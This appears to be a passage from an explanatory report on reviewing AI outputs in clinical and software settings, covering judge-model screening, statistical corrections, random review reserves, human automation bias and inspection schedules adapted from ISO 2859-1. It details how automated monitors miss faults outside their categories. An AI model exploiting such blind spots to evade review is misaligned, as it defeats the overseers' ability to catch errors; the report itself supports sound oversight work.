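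Rejection is also a doubtful measure of error. The predictor was almost as accurate without the question's text (71.5 percent), so it mostly learned which users tend to reject answers. In cardiology, physicians rejected nine of ten rated answers, while nurse practitioners rejected one of 40. Physicians who gave reasons complained of false information and missing details. Some nurse practitioners may have needed less detail, but others may have overlooked similar faults. If a hospital reviewed only answers with a high predicted risk of rejection, it would mostly review answers to its most critical users and could neglect patients whose clinicians rarely complain.

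The people who rate answers also differ from those who don't. Residents used the tool often but rarely rated its answers, while registered nurses gave feedback more often. Unell and colleagues left the study of this difference's effect for later work.

### How often judge models agree with experts

When a judge model does the screening, its mistakes determine which faults reviewers never see. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* covers 134 studies, but only a small share report comparable measures of agreement with experts:

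| Measure | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of verdicts that match | 13 | 0.66 to 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement | 10 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation between scores | 13 | 0.40 to 0.94 | 0.69 |

Agreement depends partly on whether the judge has to match one expert or most of them. In one study, the judge matched at least one expert in 83 percent of cases but the majority in only 51 percent. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* reports that agreement also varies with the type of work, from 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation and from 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning, where experts also disagree with one another.

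When faults are rare, a judge can agree with experts on most outputs and still be useless for screening. If 5 percent of outputs are faulty, a judge that passes everything will agree with the experts 95 percent of the time and catch no faults. A hospital therefore needs to know what share of the faulty outputs the judge flags, and measuring that requires enough faulty examples.

Of the 49 studies in the MedJUDGE review, 13 had no human validators, and the other 36 had a median of three. None of the studies tested whether a judge's verdicts stayed consistent over time. In 27 of them, every judge came from OpenAI's GPT family. A judge may share gaps in knowledge with the model it grades, especially if both come from the same family, so the review recommends using a judge from a different family.

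### Faults that the judge was never tested on

A judge's measured accuracy applies only to the kinds of faults in its validation sample. Suppose experts confirm that a judge catches 90 percent of unsupported statements in patient summaries. The hospital then connects the summarizer to a medication list, and the summarizer starts mixing up current and discontinued drugs. The 90 percent figure wasn't measured on this new fault, and if the judge's instructions don't mention it, the flagged rate may not change.

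A change in the material alone can make an automated screener less reliable. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* describes a study in which Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts. Its agreement with people fell from a kappa of 0.78 on the original concepts to 0.24 on altered ones.

A new fault can also go unreported because the screening system has nowhere to record it. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) examined an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. People read 100 test conversations and confirmed 23 defects. The automated gate, which decided whether a conversation had failed, flagged none.

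The judge model scored whether the agent understood the customer's intent, used the brand's voice, and personalized the service. But in many of the defects, the agent lost track of the shopping cart or mishandled the customer's confirmation. In one test, a customer mentioned a dairy allergy and then asked to confirm an order anyway. The judge had no safety category and recorded the problem under brand voice.

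The judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. A keyword search classed 114 of these notes as about confirmations or the cart, and the judge had filed 113 of those under brand voice. None of the notes affected the gate, which failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. The score of zero is therefore mainly evidence that the system was badly connected. A judge with better categories and a working link to the gate would probably have caught more.

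An inexpensive precaution in early deployment is to include a space on the judge's form for problems that fit no category and have staff read those notes every week. Several similar notes would be a reason to define a new category and test the judge on it. This won't help with faults that the judge doesn't detect.

### Correcting a flagged rate for the judge's errors

If experts have measured how often a judge misses faults and raises false alarms, a formula can correct its count. The judge's sensitivity is the share of faulty outputs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound outputs that it passes. If the true fault rate is θ, the judge will flag a share p of all outputs:

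p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for the true rate. The result is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after the two researchers who published it in 1978:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 10 percent of outputs and has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 95 percent:

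θ = (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75 = 0.067

The true rate is about 6.7 percent, so about 67 of every 1,000 outputs are faulty. The judge flags 53 of these and 47 of the 933 sound outputs, for a total of 100. Nearly half the flags are false alarms, even though the judge correctly passes about 95 percent of the sound outputs, because sound outputs far outnumber faulty ones.

For the same reason, a small error in estimating specificity can greatly change the corrected rate. With a specificity of 92 percent, that rate would be only 2.8 percent. Experts have to label many outputs to measure specificity this precisely. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 164 pairs of reviewers' comments on scientific papers. The model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, a specificity of 96.8 percent. With only 94 dissimilar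 pairs, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 91 to 99 percent. If the model flagged 10 percent of a large collection, the true rate could be anywhere from 1 to 11 percent, even before allowing for uncertainty about its sensitivity.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval to the correction and a method for allocating expert labels to narrow the interval. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the correction works only if the judge is better than random guessing. When the judge is only slightly better, the denominator is close to zero and the estimate becomes unstable, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). If the judge flags nothing, as happened with the coffee agent's gate, the formula can't recover the number of faults the judge missed.

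The formula also holds only if sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same since the experts measured them. They are most likely to have changed just after a new feature or model arrives. If the judge in the first example caught only 40 percent of a new mix of faults, the same flagged rate of 10 percent would mean a true rate of 14.3 percent.

### Why some review must stay random

To find out what the screen misses, people have to read some of the outputs it passed. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 outputs. Staff read all 100, plus a random 45 of the other 900:

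| Group | Outputs | Read | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 100 | 27 | 27 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 45 | 1 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 145 | 28 | 47 |

Each of the 45 sampled outputs represents 20 unflagged ones, so the single error among them counts as 20. Adding the 27 errors among the flagged outputs gives an estimate of 47 errors in all 1,000 outputs. A hospital that counted only the flagged cases would report 27.

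The estimate has a wide margin because it depends heavily on one error. For one error in 45, the exact 95 percent interval is 0.06 to 11.8 percent. Applying that range to the 900 unflagged outputs gives a total of 28 to about 133 errors, so the screen may have caught anywhere from a fifth to nearly all of them.

The margin shrinks as random reviews accumulate. If staff read 45 unflagged outputs from each weekly batch of 1,000 and found seven errors in seven weeks, the interval would narrow to between 35 and 68 errors per batch. But they can combine the weeks only if the model, the judge and the type of work stayed much the same.

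The random reserve makes review somewhat less efficient. In this example, staff found 27 errors in 100 flagged outputs and one error in 45 unflagged outputs. They would have found only about seven by reading 145 randomly chosen outputs. Reading both flagged and unflagged outputs keeps most of the benefit of screening and lets staff estimate how many errors it misses.

The reserve also lets staff notice faults that no automated signal covers. They should look for anything wrong, including problems outside the judge's categories, without knowing which outputs the judge flagged. A larger reserve makes sense while a tool is new, because nobody yet knows what the screen misses. If staff find a new fault in the reserve, they can add it to the judge's instructions and search older outputs for it.

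### Combining many judge scores with a few human labels

Staff can also use a judge's scores to get a more precise error rate from the same number of human labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives a formula for one such method, prediction-powered inference:

Estimated rate = H + λ(J_all − J_sample)

H is the fault rate people find in a random sample. J_sample is the share of that sample the judge flags, and J_all is the share it flags in a much larger set. The weight λ determines how much the judge's scores count.

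Suppose people read 200 outputs from a set of 10,000 and find faults in 16, or 8 percent. The judge flags 24 of the 200, or 12 percent, but only 10 percent of the full set. The sample probably contains more faulty outputs than usual by chance, so the estimate should come down. If the judge flagged 14 of the 16 faulty outputs, the best weight is about 0.57:

Estimated rate = 8% + 0.57 × (10% − 12%) = 6.9%

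The standard error falls from 1.9 points to 1.4. Without the judge's scores, people would need to label about 370 outputs to get the same precision. The saving depends on how closely the judge's flags match the human labels. If the two are unrelated, the best weight is close to zero, and the estimate is the rate people found in the sample.

This method is safer for a new use than applying the Rogan–Gladen formula with old error rates, because the human labels come from the current outputs. But each new model needs its own labels, while a hospital using the Rogan–Gladen formula can reuse earlier measurements of the judge as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

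Automated screening reduces human review less when the judge is mediocre. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 as a judge on about 55,000 comparisons in which people had chosen between two models' answers. GPT-5.2 agreed with people's choices 68.3 percent of the time. The researchers therefore trained a second program to predict when the judge would agree with people, so they could filter out its less reliable verdicts.

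The human labels also have to come from a suitable sample. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions of the method assume people chose the cases without regard to earlier results, although newer versions allow some kinds of adaptive selection. A hospital can't simply use the labels from its flagged queue, where errors are far more common than elsewhere. The random reserve can supply suitable labels for the unflagged outputs. The method estimates an overall rate but doesn't identify which outputs are faulty. If a new fault is missing from the human-labeled outputs and the judge doesn't detect it, even millions of judge scores won't show how common it is.

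## How many errors human reviewers catch, and what checking costs

In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewed patient messages drafted by a language model and caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors the researchers had planted. If physicians did no better in ordinary use, most of the errors in the drafts would reach patients. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as a comparison for its own tests of judge models.

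Reviewers whose only task is to find errors can do much better. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test on 200 radiology reports with planted errors, including omissions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. Senior radiologists caught 89.3 percent of the errors, and attending radiologists and residents caught 80.0 percent. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent in notes produced by speech recognition.

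The kind of error may explain part of the difference. A misspelling is visible in the report, and a speech recognition error often leaves a garbled sentence. A language model's mistake usually reads smoothly, so a physician may have to open the patient's record to find it. The studies also differ in their reviewers and tasks, so a hospital can't assume that its own staff would match any of these catch rates.

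The physicians in Biro's experiment caught omissions about as often as factual errors, although *For the record* suggests that omissions are especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. Judge models were worse at detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues gave eight versions of a judge pairs of clinical notes, one correct and one with a single error. The judges ranked the two notes correctly 79 to 94 percent of the time when the error was added or altered content, but only 50 to 63 percent of the time when a fact was missing, where chance is 50 percent. Human reviewers therefore probably add the most to automated screening when they look for what a draft leaves out.

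### Trials of automation bias

Training does not prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those given error-free advice scored 84.9 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

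If the flawed advice did harm only in the three cases that contained it, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. But the trial compared flawed advice with error-free advice, so it doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better with no advice.

Experience reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms while seeing suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product.

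| Readers | Correct ratings otherwise | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. If a tool does well on easy cases in its first week, people may therefore trust it too much on harder ones.

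*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a much lower rate in pathology. In 560 assessments with AI support, experts estimated whether a percentage was above or below a 25 percent threshold. They switched their answer to agree with the AI 67 times, and 38 of those switches were from right to wrong. These 38 make up 7 percent of all assessments, but the total includes cases in which the AI was right and could not have misled them. Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

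All three experiments tested advice, while most hospital tools produce drafts. A physician can form an opinion about a case before looking at advice, but someone who edits a draft starts from the model's version. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. A summary of a long patient record may therefore be riskier than the trials suggest.

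### When errors become rare

The planted errors in these experiments were common, affecting half of the written cases and 30 percent of the later mammograms. In ordinary use, errors may be much rarer, and people tend to miss a larger share of rare targets. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for target objects in a simulated baggage check. They missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did. They also gave up sooner when targets were rare.

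At those rates, people searching 1,000 images would miss 35 targets if there were 500, and three if there were ten. A better tool will therefore usually let fewer errors through, even if its reviewers pay less attention. The greater danger is that a hospital will misread its review figures. Suppose 5 percent of drafts contain an error throughout the year. Reviewers catch 80 percent of these errors at first, but only 40 percent after months of mostly sound drafts. The reported error rate falls from 4 percent to 2 percent, although the tool has not improved.

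Reviewers' attention may fade when errors are rare because they go so long without finding one. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each draft and catches 80 percent of errors will find one about every 75 minutes if 5 percent of drafts are faulty, but only about every twelve and a half hours if 0.5 percent are.

The baggage experiment indicates the direction of this effect better than its size. Its participants knew what they were looking for and took only seconds over each image, whereas someone checking a summary has to look for many kinds of error and compare the text with the record. A reviewer can also stop opening the record and read only the summary, so the loss could be larger than in the baggage experiment.

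### Test errors and second readers

A hospital can estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch by adding known errors to some drafts. If reviewers catch 21 of 30 test errors, their detection rate is about 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 51 to 85 percent. If they also found 14 real errors in the same period, the likely total is 14 / 0.7 = 20, so they missed about six. Staff must make sure that no test error reaches a patient's record.

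Test errors have to be as hard to find as real ones. Gupta and colleagues' judge models did much better on planted errors than on real ones, and the same may be true of people. Adding test errors also makes errors more common, which might keep reviewers alert but could make their ordinary detection rate look better than it is. Planted errors are a proven way to measure detection in experiments, but those experiments don't show that routinely adding test errors improves detection.

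When researchers plant errors for a test, clinicians should also check how serious those errors are. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists read reports without knowing how many errors each contained. They logged an average of 0.1 errors per reading in reports with no planted errors and 4.2 in reports with five to seven. The researchers had intended every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists rated 71 percent of the hallucinations they found as insignificant.

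A second, independent reader is another remedy. If each reader misses a share m of the errors, the share that both miss is:

P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m)

Here, ρ measures how strongly the two readers tend to miss the same errors. It is 0 if their misses are unrelated.

| Errors each reader catches | Two readers, ρ = 0 | Two readers, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51% | 45% |
| 80% | 96% | 91% |

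Double reading takes twice the time, and staff who only want to find as many errors as possible would do better to read new drafts. Suppose 10 percent of drafts have an error and each reader catches 30 percent of those errors. Staff will find about six errors by reading 200 drafts once, but about five at best by reading 100 drafts twice.

A second reader is more useful for high-risk outputs, for building a reference set, and for estimating how many errors reviewers miss. Suppose one reader finds 12 errors, another finds 10, and six of those errors are the same. The second reader caught half of the errors the first reader found. If the second reader's 10 errors are also half of the total, there are about 20 errors. The two readers found 16 between them, so about four remain. The true number is probably higher, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot.

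*Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* describes double reading, an established practice in radiology, as slow, expensive and imperfect. Even experienced radiologists miss up to 10 percent of subtle errors that matter. Senior radiologists at large Chinese hospitals review more than 100 reports a day on average, and the paper names fatigue as one cause of errors. This is a reason to keep review sessions short, but only indirect evidence that doing so helps.

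### Source links, rubrics and warnings

Links from an AI's claims to their sources, like Scout's citations, make checking faster, but they can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each. The physicians then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The table covers the decisions in which only the physician or only the AI was right at first.

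| | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source did |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: physician adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| AI wrong: physician kept the correct answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The numbers in the second row are small. The physicians also judged the sources themselves, so a persuasive answer might have influenced both their view of the sources and their final decision. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that the links caused the harm, but it shows that a physician can look at the source behind a wrong answer and still accept the answer.

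Source links can't reveal an omission, since a missing fact has no link. Fox and colleagues found that judge models did better when they first listed the facts in the conversation and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 36.9 percent of notes with an omission and 6.2 percent of sound notes, compared with 8.3 and 6.5 percent for the best ordinary judge. Their study did not test the method on human reviewers, but a clinician could easily try it by writing down the few facts a summary must contain before opening the draft.

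Written rubrics mainly make reviewers more consistent. *One note in three* (2026), a study of three commercial note-writing tools, used AI models to review suspected errors. Changing only the models' instructions raised the share of errors they confirmed from 9.3 to 79.0 percent. Between 28 and 97 percent of the sampled notes contained an error, depending on the standard. Two hospitals using different standards could therefore report very different error rates for the same tool.

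Clinicians disagree about severity too. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), pairs of clinical reviewers judged whether planted errors would change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, and agreed on 69.2 percent of 117 cases. Agreement rose to 84 percent after excluding four types of error that can mislead a reader without directly changing a decision, such as overconfidence. A hospital that needs a starting point can use QUEST, a rubric from *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024). The rubric is based on 142 studies and covers 17 aspects of an answer, including accuracy, completeness and harm.

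Warnings improved physicians' scores in a randomized trial. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light showing how accurate three other models considered each recommendation. The physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a 95 percent interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't separate the effects of the two warnings, and the traffic light won't help with an error that the other models also miss.

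Reviewers also don't always act on warnings. In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians edited AI summaries with software that flagged possible hallucinations and omissions, but they removed or rewrote only 56 percent of the hallucinated sentences.

### Time felt and time measured

Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* describes a ten-week pilot in 2025 on a 24-bed hospital unit. Each morning, 11 physicians received AI-drafted discharge summaries for their patients, which they could edit or ignore. In feedback on 100 summaries, they reported omissions in 25 percent, inaccuracies in 20 percent and hallucinations in 2 percent. These are only the errors the physicians noticed, so the true rates may be higher.

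The physicians rated 88 unedited summaries as harmless, 21 as potentially causing mild harm and one as likely to cause moderate harm. These ratings total 110, so they aren't percentages of the 100 summaries. The most serious case involved a patient who had switched to antibiotic tablets. The summary omitted that the patient had finished a course of treatment and was taking the tablets to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers later decided that the summary posed no risk.

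The physicians thought they were saving more than ten minutes per summary, but the record system's logs showed they saved three minutes at best. The researchers suggest that checking and revising a draft felt easier than writing from scratch. The physicians' burnout scores also fell, so the tool may have been worthwhile even though it saved little time.

For 100 summaries, the saving would be more than 16 hours according to the physicians' estimate, but at most five according to the logs. If a second person spent three minutes auditing each summary, the audit would use up the entire measured saving. A hospital should therefore base its review budget on the logs and audit only a sample.

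The pattern is similar for patient messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and finds inconsistent time savings, although many clinicians felt less burdened. In one study, drafts cut response times by about 20 seconds per message, or 7 percent, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. But the researchers estimated that reading a draft without using it more than doubled the time spent on a message, as TechTarget reports, though they couldn't tell for certain when clinicians had done this.

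### Pull requests from coding agents

Software teams already have a routine for manual review. A developer proposes a change in a pull request, and usually someone else reads it before it becomes part of the project. AI agents can now open pull requests much faster than people can. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) collected 456,535 pull requests that five coding agents had opened on GitHub by June 2025. OpenAI's Codex, released less than two months earlier, had opened about 90 percent of them.

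One developer submitted 164 pull requests in three days with an agent's help, nearly as many as the 176 they had submitted over three years without one. If a careful review takes ten minutes, those 164 would take more than 27 hours to review, or about nine hours a day for three days.

Li and colleagues compared 7,122 of the agents' pull requests from popular projects with 6,628 that people had written. Projects accepted the agents' work less often, but they reviewed and merged Codex's pull requests faster than people's. This led the researchers to question how thorough the reviews were, though agents' changes also tended to be simpler, which could also explain the speed. The comparison doesn't measure how many faults reviewers missed, and newer agents may have a higher acceptance rate.

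Passing tests is not enough reason to skip review, because in METR's study, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. A team can instead decide how long to review each pull request based on its risk. If it receives 55 a day and five of them affect logins, payments or stored data, spending 30 minutes on each of those five and three minutes on each of the other 50 would take five hours. Spending 30 minutes on all 55 would take more than 27 hours.

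The data from Li and colleagues suggest that many of the agents' changes are simple enough for a shorter review, but they don't show whether such routing catches more faults. A simple change can still be dangerous. Deleting one line can remove a permission check, for example, so the team should consider what the code controls as well as the size of the change. It should also fully review a few randomly chosen low-risk changes.

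### Who does the checking

People who check a model's output as part of their own work, such as physicians signing notes or developers submitting code, take the time from their other tasks, and it rarely appears in a budget. Lee, in *AI in Clinical Practice*, a set of workshop slides from April 2026, gives the example of a physician who signs a note in five seconds between patients. The figure is illustrative rather than measured, but such quick sign-offs can happen when a hospital requires a check without allowing time for it. A developer who submits an agent's code without reading it leaves the checking to the reviewer.

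Auditing has a visible cost when an employer assigns it as a duty and pays for the hours. The work tends to fall on a few senior people, such as the radiologists who review more than 100 reports a day. If the employer instead adds auditing to clinicians' normal work, it may get few reviews. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI tool for 7,545 notes over two months and evaluated 356 of them, or about 11 each.

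Auditors can work without interruption and apply a common rubric, but they know less about each patient. At the same workshop, the rheumatologist Jinoos Yazdany described a visit where a doctor and patient agreed to stop the drug tacrolimus because of serious side effects, but the AI-written note read "Continue tacrolimus." The doctor could recognize the error at once, while an auditor would have needed a recording or transcript of the visit.

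## Inspection rules that raise and lower the amount of review

An institution that reads many of a new tool's outputs in the first weeks needs a rule for when it can read fewer. Manufacturers and food inspectors face a similar decision and use acceptance sampling, in which they examine a random sample from a batch, then accept or reject the whole batch. The best-known rules are in ISO 2859-1, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization. *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (Vandenbemden, 2026) traces them to MIL-STD 105, a standard that the US military later withdrew.

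### How inspectors judge a batch

The standard's word for a batch is "lot". A sampling plan sets the number of items to examine, n, and the largest number of faulty items the sample may contain, c. Inspectors choose a plan to fit the acceptance quality limit, the worst average fault rate the buyer will tolerate.

A sample can lead inspectors to reject a good lot, which is the producer's risk, or to accept a bad one, which is the consumer's risk. FAO's *Information document for the General guidelines on sampling (CXG 50-2004)*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, gives 5 percent and 10 percent as typical values for these risks. One of its example plans has a limit of 1.5 percent, with n = 50 and c = 2. If a share p of the items is faulty and the lot is much larger than the sample, the chance of accepting it is:

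P(accept) = Σ C(50, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(50 − i)  (summed from i = 0 to 2)

C(50, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of 50. Under this plan, inspectors accept 96 percent of lots in which 1.5 percent of items are faulty, and about 10 percent of lots in which 10.3 percent are faulty.

### The switching rules

Inspectors start with normal inspection. Later results can move them to tightened inspection, which has a stricter pass mark, or to reduced inspection, which uses a smaller sample. The table gives the rules of the 1999 edition, as FAO's *Information Document on Practical Examples of Sampling Plans* and SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* present them.

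| Change | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Inspectors reject two lots out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | They accept five lots in a row |
| Normal to reduced | They reject none of ten lots |
| Reduced to normal | They reject one lot |
| Tightened to a complete stop | They reject five lots while on tightened inspection |

Switching to tightened inspection is compulsory, but switching to reduced inspection is optional. FAO's ten-lot rule for switching to reduced inspection is a simplification. The chart from SQC Online requires a "switching score" of at least 30. After a stop, inspection resumes only once the producer has improved the process.

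The rules reveal declines that a single sample often misses. For the example plan, the chances are:

| True fault rate | Inspectors accept a given lot | They move to tightened inspection within five lots | They accept ten lots in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.8% | Under 0.1% | 98% |
| 1.5% | 96% | 1.4% | 67% |
| 5% | 54% | 76% | 0.2% |
| 10.3% | 10% | Over 99.9% | Almost 0% |

At a fault rate of 5 percent, more than three times the limit, inspectors still accept over half of the lots. But they will probably move to tightened inspection by the fifth lot, and they have almost no chance of qualifying for reduced inspection.

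The current edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), adds skip-lot inspection, which lets inspectors accept some lots without examining them. The final draft, in iTeh Standards' *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes*, permits this after ten lots with good results, provided the producer has a satisfactory quality assurance system. Inspectors then examine two lots in five, chosen at random.

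### What carries over to model outputs, and what doesn't

ISO intends the standard for records and administrative procedures as well as goods, so an institution could treat each day's outputs as a lot. Setting the rules in advance would stop a manager from cutting review just because staff are busy. The institution could also follow the standard's rule that reduced inspection begins only after a long run of good results and ends after one bad lot.

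However, the standard assumes a continuing series of lots from one producer using one process. A day's outputs may include summaries, translations and insurance letters, which go wrong in different ways. Random sampling also selects few outputs from rare uses. If 20 of 1,000 daily outputs are translations, a random sample of 30 a day will include only about 12 translations in 20 days. The institution should therefore reserve some reviews for rare and new uses, and give those reviews less weight when it calculates an overall error rate.

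Errors also differ in how much harm they do. The standard partly allows for this by letting inspectors sort faults into classes, with a very low limit for the most serious. But under the example plan, inspectors accept 99.8 percent of lots in which one item in 200 is faulty. That may be reasonable for blemished fruit but not for fatal doses. A lot should fail if its sample contains any serious error.

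A factory can hold back a batch until inspectors have finished, whereas a clinician may use a summary seconds after the model writes it. Rejecting a day's summaries would mean finding out who had already relied on them, and rereading 1,000 of them at four minutes each would take about 67 hours.

The biggest difference is that one update, which the vendor may not announce, can change every output at once. A long clean record is therefore weak evidence about a new version, so skip-lot inspection is especially risky, and reading a few outputs every day is safer. If an institution reviewed outputs on only two days in five, chosen at random, there would be a 22 percent chance (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) that nobody read any in the first three days after a bad update.

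### Thirty reviews a day

Consider a hypothetical institution whose tool produces 1,000 outputs each working day. Two reviewers each have an hour a day, and a careful review takes four minutes:

2 × 60 / 4 = 30 reviews a day

The reviewers can read 3 percent of the outputs. If one output in 200 has a certain serious fault, the tool produces about five faulty outputs a day. The formula used for Duke's Scout gives the chance that a random sample includes at least one:

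| Working days | Random reviews | Chance of seeing the fault | Faulty outputs produced by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 14% | 5 |
| 5 | 150 | 53% | 25 |
| 20 | 600 | 95% | 100 |

A random sample can therefore reveal that a fault exists, but it will not stop most of the faulty outputs. Until someone fixes the fault, users' only protection against the rest is to check what they receive.

These figures assume that reviewers recognize every fault they read. If they catch 70 percent of the errors planted in a test, the chance of detection falls to 41 percent within five days and 88 percent within twenty. Reaching 95 percent would take 29 days.

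The chance that a review sample includes the fault depends on the number of reviews rather than the share of outputs reviewed. With 10,000 outputs a day, 30 random reviews a day would still have a 53 percent chance of including the fault within five days, but the tool would have produced 250 faulty outputs by then instead of 25. An institution that expands access without adding reviewers will learn about a fault just as soon, but more people will have received faulty outputs.

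### Dividing the time between random and flagged outputs

Now suppose a judge model flags 50 outputs a day, and reviewers spend part of their two hours on a random selection of those and the rest on a random selection from all 1,000 outputs. The benefit depends on whether the judge detects the fault. In the table, it flags either three of the five faulty outputs each day or none.

| Random and flagged reviews per day | Chance of seeing the fault in 5 days, judge flags 3 of 5 | Same, judge flags none | Days for a 95% chance, judge flags none |
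|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 0 | 53% | 53% | 20 |
| 20 and 10 | 97% | 39% | 30 |
| 15 and 15 | 99% | 31% | 40 |
| 10 and 20 | Over 99% | 22% | 60 |
| 0 and 30 | Almost 100% | 0% | Never |

When the judge model works, ten flagged reviews a day bring most of the benefit. More flagged reviews add little and make it harder to find faults the judge can't detect, so 20 random and 10 flagged reviews a day is a reasonable start. An institution that doesn't have a judge model yet can use the ten for complaints and low ratings, and any left over for random outputs.

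### When there is too much to read

Reading all 50 flagged outputs and 20 random ones would take four hours and 40 minutes a day. To fit them into two hours, reviewers would have to spend less than two minutes on each.

Reviewers may not find more errors by reading faster. If they catch 80 percent of errors when they spend four minutes on each output but only 40 percent when they spend two, reading 60 outputs in two hours will reveal no more errors than reading 30.

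Limiting use of the tool is better than limiting the time for each review. If someone has to read every flagged output, the institution could restrict access so that the tool produces only 200 outputs a day, of which the judge would flag about ten. If 40 of the 50 flags come from medication lists, suspending that use would also leave ten flags to review, and the other uses would stay available. The institution could also pay for more review hours.

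When most flags are for minor faults, reviewers can read a random ten out of fifty and multiply the number of errors they find by five to estimate the total. Taking the ten oldest or easiest cases would make that estimate unreliable. If staff need to see the most dangerous cases first, they can rank the queue by possible harm, but they should leave the cases chosen this way out of the estimate.

### When to read less

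The following schedule is an example for the same institution. A serious error is one that could cause lasting harm, and staff should agree on examples before launch.

| Stage | Reviews per day | Staff time per day | Requirement for the next stage | Days for a 95% chance of seeing a new 1-in-200 fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 20 random, 10 flagged | 2 hours | 600 random reviews in a row without a serious error | 30 |
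| Reduced | 10 random, 5 flagged | 1 hour | Another 600, plus a validated metric for each known serious fault | 60 |
| Continuing | 5 random, plus any serious complaints | 20 minutes, plus complaints | None; this stage lasts as long as the tool is in use | 120 |

The last column assumes that only random reviews can find the fault. It shows that when reviewers read less, a new fault can go unnoticed for months. The second step therefore also requires metrics, although they cover only known faults.

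Every new tool starts at the full stage. It can move to the reduced stage after 30 working days at the earliest, and to the continuing stage after another 60, or 18 weeks in total. Before either move, the institution should measure what share of planted errors its reviewers catch. If they catch 70 percent, the institution would need about 855 clean reviews instead of 600.

Requiring a run of 600 reviews without a serious error is a strict test. A tool that makes such an error in one output in 200 will pass only 5 percent of the time, but a much better tool, with one in 2,000, will still fail 26 percent of the time. In industrial inspection, this chance of rejecting a good product is called the producer's risk, and it is usually set at about 5 percent.

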